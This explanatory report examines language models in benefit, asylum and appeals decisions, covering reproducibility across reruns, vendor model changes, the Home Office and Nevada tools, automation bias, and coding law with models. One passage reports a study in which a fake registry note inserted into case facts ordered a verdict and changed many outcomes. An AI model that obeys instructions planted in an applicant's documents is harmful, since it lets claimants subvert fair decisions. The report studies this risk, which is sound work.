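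A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no faulty analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently in different runs. This should worry an agency more than obvious nonsense would, because a reviewer who saw only one answer from a pair would have no reason to object to it.

Newer models can do much better on an ordinary case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a dispute about a car accident and asked whether to apply the law of Kansas, which capped some damages, or that of Nebraska, which did not. Their eight versions of the case varied the place of the accident, the legal test and which party seemed more sympathetic. GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, 25 per version, even though its temperature was fixed at 1. Gemini 3 Pro matched it, while six other models gave the expected answer in 50 to 92 per cent of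 runs. That answer was fairly clear in this case, so the result does not show that GPT-5 would be as steady on the 500 cases that split the appeals judges.

Other recent tests still find some variation. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose between two courses of action in clinical dilemmas, and about 3 per cent of plain reruns departed from a model's usual choice. When Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled contract provisions for *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), repeated calls disagreed on 6 of 90 labels in one set-up and 9 of 90 in another. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model judging whether answers met a marking criterion gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 repeats.

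Results were least reproducible on the task closest to welfare work, though the models tested were small. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had two models rank homeless people by vulnerability. The correlation between rankings from different runs ranged from almost zero to moderate, so a person's place in the queue could depend heavily on the run.

### The same facts in different words

Asking a model the identical question again does not show whether rewording it would change the answer. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that a model can become more consistent when a question is repeated and less consistent when it is reworded, or the reverse, so an agency has to measure both kinds of consistency.

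The results depend heavily on the model. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reworded questions about human rights cases without changing the facts or the legal authority, and five small open models changed their verdict on 14 to 23 per cent of them. The clinical study used stronger models, and their answers changed in fewer than 9 per cent of trials, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 3 per cent for reruns with identical wording. When that study reversed the values at stake in a dilemma, the answers changed far more often, as they should have.

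Benefit files also contain a lot of emotional material that is irrelevant to entitlement. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, gave eight models cases with firm rules, such as a mortgage application with a credit score of 672 where the minimum was 680. They added either a vivid story of hardship or a dull passage of similar length, for example about a botanical garden. The decision differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, or 2.9 per cent. The hardship story helped the applicant in 45 per cent of those 194 pairs and hurt in the rest, which looks more like ordinary variation between runs than sympathy.

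That result should reassure anyone who worries that articulate applicants do better, but it does not rule out applicants influencing a model through the text they send. *Cited but Not Consulted* added a fake registry note to the case facts that told the model which verdict to give, and 19 to 41 per cent of verdicts changed. An official might also be fooled by a forged note, but would probably not obey a sentence in the claimant's own letter ordering them to approve the claim.

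### What a 3 per cent reversal rate means for 100,000 claims

The reversal rate here is the share of claims whose result changes when the agency runs them a second time. Several of these studies found figures of about 3 per cent, although each measured something slightly different. At that rate, an agency that reran 100,000 decided claims would give about 3,000 people a different answer.

The rate does not show how many people were at risk. Perhaps 6,000 of the claims are equally likely to go either way and the rest are stable, in which case half of the 6,000 change on a second run. Or perhaps every claim has a 1.5 per cent chance of an unusual result, which also produces a reversal rate of about 3 per cent. In that second case, the agency could run each claim three times and follow the majority, which would remove nearly all the stray results. Following the majority would not settle the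 6,000 close claims, because each would still be equally likely to go either way, so those should go to an official. Repeated runs would help the agency find them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, one decision model's verdicts changed over five passes only when it had given them a probability close to 50 per cent.

An auditor can check a system by rerunning a random sample of claims once each. If the reversal rate is r, the chance that n reruns all match the original results is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one reversal, the auditor therefore needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) reruns.

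| Reversal rate | Changed results in 100,000 claims | Reruns needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 99 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |

One reversal proves that the system is not fully reproducible, but estimating the rate takes a larger sample. If 30 of 1,000 reruns changed, the true rate would probably lie between 2 and 4 per cent. GPT-5 was correct in all 200 runs, but its error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, or 1,500 decisions in 100,000. Those runs also covered only versions of a single case.

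To show Mrs Doyle how stable the decision on her claim is, the agency would have to rerun her own file, not just other people's. If the model refuses her in 80 per cent of runs, the agency would need 14 reruns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one grant. She could also keep applying, and five applications would give her a 67 per cent chance of at least one grant. That is unfair to everyone who accepts the first refusal.

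### When the vendor changes or retires the model

All these tests require the original model to be available. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, reports that vendors retire hosted versions within 12 to 18 months of release. Reviews can reach back further than that, as Robodebt did when it asked people about earnings from five years earlier.

For *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Facchini had four language models decide in September 2025 how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. About a year later, vendors had retired two of the models, and he could no longer reach a third through the same service. The fourth remained available under its old name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage was about four-fifths of its original size. Vendors promised between zero and six months' notice of changes,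 and they missed their own notice periods in both cases Facchini could check.

When a vendor changes a model but keeps its name, users are less likely to notice than when the vendor withdraws it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on invented and real eligibility rules in March 2026 and repeated the tests in April with the same instructions. On a fictional law about certifying spacecraft crews, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 61 correct answers out of 68 to 67, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. They could not repeat the test on GPT-5.3 because OpenAI had withdrawn it. They infer that the vendors changed the models without announcing it. They work for a company that sells a rule engine, and they had to correct or retract two earlier findings, at least one because of a fault in their test software. But Opus 4.6 had failed the same seven cases on every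 run in March, so chance is a poor explanation for its improvement.

A dated or fixed model name gives only partial protection. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model, but reports that one such model's behaviour still drifted. The paper suggests that the cause may be the software that serves the model, which customers cannot keep from changing. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), a dated version of GPT-4o gave opposite results in May and June 2026, over eight runs each time.

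An agency can avoid most of this by keeping its own copy of a model whose weights are public. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026), a study of Canadian refugee decisions, sorted tens of thousands of documents with an open model on the researchers' own server, so that anyone could repeat the work with an identical copy. For official decisions, the agency would also have to keep the instruction, the documents the model received, the temperature and seed, and the software that ran the model. Ideally, it should also keep the same type and number of chips, since a change in either can alter the answer. An agency that prefers a rented model could require the vendor by contract to keep the version running until the time for appeals has passed.

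If the old model is no longer available, the agency can only give Mrs Doyle's file to a newer one, which is like handing it to a different official. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that most chatbots' scores for the same presidential action changed less over 25 days than they differed from other chatbots' scores on a single day.

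A fresh decision may be all Mrs Doyle needs, because internal review usually means someone looks at the claim again. But it would not help an agency that discovers a fault two years later and has to find everyone the fault affected. Robodebt's averaging was a distinct step that the government could trace, but a retired language model leaves only the letters it wrote, so the agency would have to decide every claim again.

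### How often officials disagree

When a human official decides a claim, the outcome also depends on luck. The 61 US federal judges who originally received the accident case followed the expected law only 52 per cent of the time. In two of the eight versions of the case, every judge gave the expected answer, but in another they split 54 per cent to 46 per cent, so two judges picked at random would have disagreed about half the time.

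The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges. Each version went to only about eight of them on average, and they had 50 minutes and no clerks. Under one of the two legal tests, they had to decide which state had the "most significant relationship" to the case, and Posner and Saran doubt that this test allowed only one answer. The judges also leaned towards Nebraska, where the badly injured passenger could recover everything. They chose it 69 per cent of the time, although the law pointed there in only 54 per cent of their cases. Some of the decisions counted as errors may have been attempts to do justice, which is one reason legislatures give people discretion.

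Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took their questions from cases that had split three-judge panels two to one, so two judges picked at random from a panel had a two-in-three chance of disagreeing. The models' instability looks modest by comparison, although the researchers chose the cases because the judges had disagreed. Administrative decisions vary too, as the unexplained gap between Australia's veterans' offices showed.

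These figures compare different officials. The closest match for a rerun would be how often one official contradicts themselves on the same file, which none of the figures measures. The distinction hardly matters to Mrs Doyle, because she did not choose the official and would not choose the run either. By that standard, a good language model with a reversal rate of 3 per cent is probably more consistent than many groups of officials, and sceptics who demand perfect repeatability are asking for something that human decision-making never had. But an agency can question an official about a strange decision, and officials do not all change their views at once, as a model's decisions can when its vendor updates the software.

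### Repeatable mistakes

A model can also be consistently wrong. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4.1 gave the expected answer in every run under South Dakota's flexible standard and in none under Wyoming's simple rule. The researchers suspect that it chose the law of the state where both parties lived, regardless of which test applied. An auditor who only reran each case would have found no reversals.

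A model may also give consistent answers because it has missed something important. When Chun and Elkins changed a fact that should have reversed the decision, the eight models responded correctly 82 per cent of the time. They did well on numerical limits such as credit scores, and did worst on two cases about whether a student's evidence was good enough. An agency would face similar questions when deciding whether someone's documents proved a claim.

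The seven spacecraft cases that Claude Opus 4.6 failed in March 2026 were all wrongful refusals. In one, the model rejected a 59-year-old veteran with 1,000 flight hours because it confused two separate exemptions. Simpson and colleagues ran each of the seven cases ten times and got 70 wrong answers, so the chance of a correct answer was very probably below 4.2 per cent. Taking the majority answer from several runs would have confirmed every refusal. The researchers could recognise the mistakes only because they had worked out the right answers beforehand. When they explicitly instructed the model to consider each exemption on its own, the wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but the model also approved 20 people who did not qualify.

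## Officials who sign what a language model drafts: British asylum and Nevada unemployment cases

An official who knew the spacecraft rules might have noticed that the model was confusing two exemptions, and agencies count on this kind of knowledge when they introduce language models. Usually, a model prepares some of the material and a person makes the decision. In Britain, a model summarises the interviews that asylum claims depend on. Nevada bought one to draft rulings on unemployment benefits. Both governments emphasise that a human decides, so a lot depends on what that person does before signing.

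### The Home Office's two asylum tools

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses two language-model tools in asylum cases. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can be 50 pages or longer. Asylum Policy Search is a chat-style assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the claimant's country. Caseworkers nationwide have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026. Both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group.

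Both tools write new text, so they can leave things out. Suppose a man mentions once, on page 31 of his transcript, that after he fled, police went to his brother's house and asked for him by name. Everything in the summary is true, including that he attended a protest and fears arrest, but it omits the visit. A caseworker who relied on it might believe him about the protest and still refuse his claim, because nothing in the summary suggests that the police know who he is.

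The Home Office answers that caseworkers do not rely on the summary. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, said that they must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, campaigners Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers do not have to verify the tools' output against the original material. Both statements can be true, since a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. If caseworkers read every transcript carefully, the man's claim is fairly safe.

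### What the pilots measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots that ran between May and December 2024. The summary tool had two eight-week phases, and the search tool had a separate pilot.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials using the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials in the comparison group | 15, then 15 | 30 |
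| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |

The 23-minute saving was 32 per cent of the time officials took to review the transcript, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. These figures are rough because officials recorded their own times and the department chose the units because they were available.

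Reviewers checked the quality of a sample of decisions from each group using the department's usual assurance process. A similar proportion passed in both groups, and the reviewers did not blame the tool for any of the failures. The evaluation does not give the sample sizes.

A bigger problem is that technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The pilot therefore compared ordinary casework with casework that used summaries the specialists had approved, so it could not show how often caseworkers would catch a bad one.

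Staff opinion was mixed. In the survey, 77 per cent said that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave them the right amount of information. Some 23 per cent were not fully confident in what it told them, which would be about six people if the figure comes from the same 26 responses. For the search tool, 79 per cent were confident that it represented the country notes accurately. However, Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), written by barristers, points out that the department does not seem to have measured how often the tool's answers were wrong.

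The officials interviewed about the summary tool said it had not influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people often do not know what influenced them, as the study of shoppers choosing stockings showed. The department acknowledged that the summary pilot was too small to test fully for different effects on different groups, and that it could not yet say whether either tool was worth the money. It recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout and doing a full evaluation afterwards.

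The time saved may mean that caseworkers read less. Illingworth (2026) argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That goes a little too far, since a reader who already knows the outline of a story can get through 50 pages faster, and officials told the evaluators that they used the summary as a refresher. But the department did not record which pages anyone opened, so it cannot rule out Illingworth's explanation.

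### What happened after the rollout

Since the rollout, caseworkers have received summaries that no specialist has checked first. Between April and July 2026, specialists reviewed a sample of 203 and failed 45, or 22 per cent. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or raised a query, and 30 of them, or 15 per cent of the original sample, failed again. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the campaigners consider both rates significantly worse than the pilot's 9 per cent.

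The 15 per cent is the fairer figure if the second review corrected the first, but it does not show that the tool got worse, because the specialists may have applied different standards. According to the freedom of information reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary now fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for consistency. The specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a poor relevance score alone does not fail it. A summary that omitted the visit to the brother's house could therefore pass.

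The campaigners stress that 203 summaries are only about 0.3 per cent of the total, which they estimated at 70,000 from the department's average caseload because the department has not said how many it produced. But if the specialists chose the 203 at random, the sample is large enough to indicate a worrying failure rate, probably between 10 and 20 per cent. On the campaigners' estimate of the total, about 10,000 summaries would have been unfit for use over four months, and checking a sample afterwards does not help the people whose summaries were not checked.

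Caseworkers can report faulty summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Some caseworkers surely noticed errors and read the transcript instead of reporting them, so the department cannot rely on the inbox to find out how many errors there are.

The search tool now gets even less scrutiny. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. She also wrote that claimants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI. Claimants do not see the summary and cannot correct it. In *Asylum*, another ministerial answer from April, Tapp (2026) would not confirm that the department would publish its data protection assessments. By October the department had released only redacted versions.

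Since April, the department has made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions a month than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29 per cent, according to Open Rights Group calculations reported by the Electronic Immigration Network. Many things affect these figures, so they do not show that the summaries slowed anyone down, but they do not support the promised savings either. Staff turnover probably contributed. Inspectors found that 882 asylum decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2 per cent, typically after about 11 months in the job, the Electronic Immigration Network reports. New staff probably benefit most from a summary and are least able to tell what is missing from it.

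The UK's borders and immigration inspectorate may look into the tools. It has asked Open Rights Group for information while it chooses next year's topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office says it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations.

### Nevada's draft rulings

Nevada's employment department wants a language model to do more than summarise. When someone appeals against a decision about unemployment benefits, a state official called a referee holds a hearing and then writes a ruling. The department has worked with Google since September 2023 on a system to draft that ruling. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) outlines the steps:

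1. The referee holds the hearing by video, and software transcribes it.
2. The system compares the transcript with state and federal law and with earlier cases.
3. It writes a recommended decision.
4. The referee verifies the findings and the law, and signs the ruling or changes it.

In the second step, the system searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals and passes what it finds to the model, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits*. In tests on old appeals, though, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that Christopher Sewell, the department's director, told reporters the department had fixed both faults.

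The contract requires a 90 per cent success rate, as judged by state workers. In 1,000 appeals, that would allow 100 wrong drafts. If referees caught 80 of them, 20 wrong rulings would still go out. That might be better or worse than before, depending on how many mistakes referees made when they wrote rulings themselves.

Officials said the system could produce a ruling in five minutes, and a spokesperson said the referee's review could add 10 to 30 minutes. Without the system, the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours. On those figures, the software would slow the easiest appeals and save the most time on the hardest ones, where half an hour is least likely to be enough for a proper check. According to an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will also know that they have become the bottleneck in a process built for speed.

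Nevada referees run the hearing, so they hear the evidence before they see the draft. That gives them one big advantage over British caseworkers who know a claimant only from the file.

If the referee misses a mistake, it may be hard to correct later. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive* mentions a fear that courts may be unable to overturn rulings based on an AI error. Nevada law treats the agency's findings of fact as conclusive if evidence supports them and there was no fraud, and limits the court to questions of law. Suppose a warehouse worker says she resigned after warning her supervisor twice about a faulty forklift, and the supervisor says she never mentioned it. The draft accepts the supervisor's account because the model overlooked a text message the worker had submitted. A judge could correct the decision if it cited the wrong statute,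 but may have to let this finding stand, even if the judge would have believed the worker, because the supervisor's testimony supports it.

Human referees also overlook text messages, and courts still defer to their findings, partly because the referee heard the witnesses and weighed what they said. That reason is much weaker if a model weighed the testimony and the referee approved the result in ten minutes.

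The department deserves some credit for delaying the launch until the drafts improved. It had planned to use the system from 2024, but Sewell said teaching it to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought". In March 2026 the system was still a few weeks from launch, according to Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), so the results described then came from old appeals. By then, the backlog that prompted the project had subsided, and the expected cost had reached $2.6 million.

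### Do people follow a machine's advice?

Critics of both systems expect officials to trust the machine too much. Experiments support them in some conditions but not in others.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students without it. They had the instruments in front of them but had stopped watching them closely. An official could likewise miss page 31 of a case file if the model's summary leaves it out.

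Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) reached a more reassuring result in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 members of the public and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw the same advice, presented as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert, and were no more likely to follow it when it came from the algorithm. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, regardless of its source. The civil servants did not, perhaps because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had recently made officials more alert to discrimination. These results suggest that people do not defer specially to machines, but officials can still follow bad advice from either source.

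Officials can also catch a machine's mistakes on the job. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied an American child-abuse hotline where a technical fault made the software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with the call and the family's records.

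That probably explains much of the difference between these studies. People catch errors when they know something about the case from a source other than the machine, but they miss them once they have stopped examining the case themselves. A Nevada referee who remembers the hearing is in a similar position to the hotline staff, while a caseworker who reads the summary first and then skims the transcript is closer to the students. None of the three studies tested drafts from a language model, however, and these are more persuasive than a number because they come with reasons.

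New caseworkers who rely on a model may also never learn to find the important facts in a long transcript themselves. The Australian legal scholar Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a similar worry about "cognitive surrender" among students, who may fail to develop research and critical thinking skills if a model does the work. Boughey also notes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If those bodies have less time for each case, agencies have more reason to catch errors before a decision goes out.

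### What British law requires of the person who signs

The safeguards on automated decisions in Britain's data protection law apply mainly when no human is meaningfully involved. In 2025, Parliament replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions, which most asylum claims contain. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

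The safeguards in Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, entitle a person to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026), these rights do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. An asylum claimant could argue that a caseworker who read only the summary was not meaningfully involved, but would first have to learn that the summary existed.

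Huq suggests filling the gap with a much older rule. In 1976, the education secretary ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with a plan to abolish its grammar schools, which its newly elected councillors wanted to keep. He thought the council could not select pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him because he had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers. The *Tameside* duty comes from this case and requires a public authority to take reasonable steps to get the information it needs to answer the legal question in front of it.

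Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority should also inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much the authority must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the output. The barristers advising Open Rights Group had applied the same duty to the asylum tools in February. They thought the Home Office needed to measure how often each tool was wrong, assess its effect on the quality of decisions, test for bias, consider alternatives, and keep monitoring after the rollout.

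The duty is less demanding than this list suggests. According to Huq, the authority decides what to investigate, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the result, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. The Home Office could point to its pilots, and many judges would hesitate to call them irrational. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can adapt, because when officials depend on a system, its reliability may become central to whether their decision is rational.

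The argument looks strongest where the department has not followed up a question raised by its own evidence. The education secretary knew about the teachers and did not ask what would happen without them. The Home Office knows that an appreciable share of summaries fail its checks, but its published evaluation did not test whether caseworkers notice the faulty ones. It has also stopped testing the search tool, although its evaluation recommended continuous monitoring.

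The barristers also think claimants have a common law right to know that AI is being used and to see the summary. Data protection law may support this right because the summary is personal data. They accept that no problem arises if the caseworker properly considers all the source material, and they do not think caseworkers are currently handing the decision itself to the AI. They were writing for a campaign group, and a court might disagree. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* said the opinion opened the way to legal challenges by applicants. In October, the group was still calling on the Home Office to suspend the tools voluntarily.

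### What a signature proves

A signature identifies the person responsible for a decision. It also shows that there is a decision to challenge, which was in doubt for the tax letter in *Pintarich*. But it doesn't show whether the caseworker spent an hour on the transcript or a minute on the summary.

Better records would help to tell them apart. Each statement in a summary could link to the passage in the transcript that supports it. The designers of the British tool left these links out of the pilot to keep it technically simple, and some officials said this reduced the time they saved. The barristers also want an audit trail of each step, to confirm that nobody discarded the source material. A log of opened pages would show if a caseworker had never reached page 31, though it cannot prove that anyone understood the pages they opened. Links alone would not reveal a fact missing from the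 summary, because the summary would have no sentence about it to link from.

Officials could also write down the main facts and a provisional view before they see the model's draft, so that they have something to compare it with. This would be easy in Nevada, where the referee has just heard the evidence. It would take up part of the time saved, especially in complicated cases.

An agency can also compare how often officials change drafts with how often the drafts are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and referees change only 30, at least 70 wrong rulings have gone out. Nevada could find out which errors referees miss by giving them old appeals with known mistakes in the drafts. It already used old appeals to test the system, and no claimant would be at risk. The Home Office could do the same with summaries that its specialists have rejected.

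In asylum cases, the most useful check is probably showing the summary to the claimant before the decision. Some claimants would need an interpreter or a lawyer, and the caseworker would have to deal with their corrections. But a claimant whose brother the police had visited would notice at once if the summary left out the visit.

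## Language models that write the rules: experiments in turning law into code

In Britain and Nevada, a language model works on each person's case. An agency could instead use one to draft its business rules before any cases arrive. Lawyers and programmers would check the draft, and an ordinary rule engine would apply the approved rules. Every decision would then come with the kind of trace expected under the 2004 principles, and the agency would not need the model again until the law changed.

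Using language models to turn law into code is attractive partly because it could cost less. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that Direct File, the US tax authority's filing system, took more than two years and $16 million to build. But the approach only works if people can recognise a correct rule, and experiments on people who code law by hand give reason to doubt that they can.

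### How reliably people turn law into code

In late 2020, Australian researchers asked three legally trained research assistants to code parts of the country's Copyright Act. In the first week, each worked alone on four exceptions that let people use copyright material for purposes such as study or news reporting. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on a list of terms, and then each coded three other sections alone. The researchers measured how similar each pair of coders' work was, both as written and after removing differences such as capital letters and verb tenses.

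| Average overlap between two coders | Week 1, no agreed terms | Week 2, agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) summarizes the result by saying that coders diverged unless they first agreed on key terms. However, most of their rules differed even when they had agreed on those terms.

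The figures exaggerate the legal disagreement, because "if A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two with the same effect. But some differences mattered. One coder treated "research or study" as a single purpose, although a court had considered the two separately. The Act lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider, and one of the three coders left out the obligation. The experiment cannot reliably measure how much the meeting helped, because it involved so few people and used different sections each week.

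In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested whether the finished software gave correct answers. They gave 15 small teams up to five hours to turn an excerpt from US bankruptcy law into an advice tool. Nine teams had only programmers, and six paired a programmer with a law student. The excerpt covers three kinds of debt that bankruptcy generally does not cancel: debts from fraud, family support payments and student loans. One person can have all three, so the tool has to assess each separately.

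Only two of the 15 tools did, one from each type of team. Several teams thought that fraudsters could escape their debts by enrolling in a course. Other tools stopped as soon as a user mentioned child support and never asked about student loans, which bankruptcy can sometimes cancel. The law students mostly seemed to understand the law, but the flowcharts and outlines they gave the programmers often left out how to handle someone with several debts. In half the mixed teams, the law student did not help test the tool. The teams had not noticed the mistakes, which the researchers found by running invented debtors through every tool.

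A government project with professional testers should do better than these students and recent graduates, who had only an afternoon, but Colorado's 900 incorrect rules suggest that it won't always. Researchers now question the older view that coding law is largely a matter of literal translation, according to Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's advice to mirror the structure of the statute comes from that older view. It is still good advice, but two people can both follow it and write different rules.

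### What language models got wrong

*AI-Powered Rules as Code* (Digital Government Hub, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute tested GPT-4o on American benefit rules in 2024 and early 2025. In one, they asked the model to fill in a blank template of food stamp rules with the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Using only its training, it got none of the income or asset limits right. When a search tool supplied passages from official manuals, it got almost everything right. It still gave the wrong approval period for Georgia, because the researchers' document collection lacked the relevant passage.

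Writing a working program was harder. The researchers chose a small task, deciding which food stamp applicants in Georgia must register for work, and gave GPT-4o a policy excerpt that they had checked was complete. They compared three approaches:

- With brief instructions, the model wrote a program that crashed because it relied on an answer about schooling that it had never asked for.
- With detailed instructions about inputs, logic and tests, the program ran more reliably, but its results were only partly correct.
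- When the model first summarised the policy, then outlined the program and then coded it, mistakes accumulated at each step and the program did not run.

The summary in the step-by-step approach included the requirement that people aged 51 to 59 register but omitted the exemptions for those who were medically unfit or caring for a child under six. This mistake is more dangerous than a crash because a program without the exemptions could run smoothly for years. The researchers found the faults by reading the code, as they had no test cases written by policy experts.

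Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, used a better benchmark, the rules that the Dutch government already uses to tell people whether they need a permit, for example to put up a wind turbine. Graus gave GPT-5.1 the legal text and the list of questions each program should include, then ran the generated programs on 13,080 combinations of answers. On average, they matched the official programs in only 51 to 53 per cent of scenarios. The share of real applicants who would get a correct answer could differ, because the test gave rare combinations the same weight as common ones. Graus had also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which probably hurt its performance.

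The model had five attempts at each program. For 19 of the 58 programs that Graus could test, at least one attempt matched the official version in every scenario. An agency without an official version for comparison would not know which attempt to keep.

Newer models do far better on at least one kind of material. Han and colleagues asked models to translate US tax forms and their instructions into code in a single pass. GPT-5.5's program completed 17.5 per cent of test returns correctly, and GPT-6's completed 95 per cent. The researchers then compared the program's value for every box on the form with sample returns written by people, and had the model rewrite the code for any box that was wrong. After these repairs, GPT-6's program completed every test return correctly, including returns by accountants that were not used in the repairs. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 52.5 to 95 per cent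 when it revised its program using the test results.

When GPT-6 calculated returns itself, without writing a program, it got only 66 per cent right, even with web search. Judging by the percentages, the researchers seem to have used slightly different numbers of returns for the two comparisons, but that doesn't explain such a wide gap. The model was much more reliable at writing the rules than at applying them, which is the best evidence so far for this division of labour.

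Tax forms are an easy case, though, because officials have already settled most questions of interpretation by telling people which boxes to add up. The test set also had only 51 returns. A program that fails on 5 per cent of similar returns would have about a 7 per cent chance of getting all 51 right.

### Checking the code against the statute and against known cases

Code is easier to check when it sits next to the law. Catala, a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced in 2021, lets programmers write each piece of code directly under the article it restates, so a lawyer checking a figure doesn't have to search thousands of lines for it. Programmers can also code a general rule and its exceptions separately, as statutes usually state them. Bae reports that a Catala version of French family benefits matched the official simulator and revealed a rule that another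 coded version had left out.

Language models can write Catala too. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Lorenzo and colleagues found that 88.8 per cent of the code GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid, meaning that it followed the grammar of the programming language. Colorado's wrong rules were presumably valid in this sense too, so the figure doesn't show how much of the code stated the law correctly.

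This layout helps only if somebody has included all the relevant law. In South Korea, whether a company counts as a small or medium enterprise depends on at least five provisions from four layers of legislation. A clause at the end of a 2014 amendment let companies keep their old status until 31 March 2018. Someone who coded only the main text would have missed it.

Agencies can also test the rules on cases with known outcomes. French tax lawyers keep a private set of test cases, and Bae reports that an independent program for running the tax code passed all 476 usable cases for 2018. But such tests can contain the same misreading as the code, which is why Citron wanted independent testers.

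Bae avoided this by comparing rules with 10,901 statements that Korean companies had made about their status in annual reports. Bae's own program agreed with the companies 83 to 86 per cent of the time without the 2014 clause and 89 to 90 per cent with it. The statements also provided evidence on the disputed question of whether companies that lost their status in 2018 could then claim a three-year grace period. Bae thought they could not, and the companies' statements matched Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings gave different answers.

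Bae does not think this settles the question. Records show how people apply a law, and people may apply it wrongly. A program that perfectly reproduced Centrelink's past debt decisions would have included Robodebt's averaging.

### Two versions of "lives alone"

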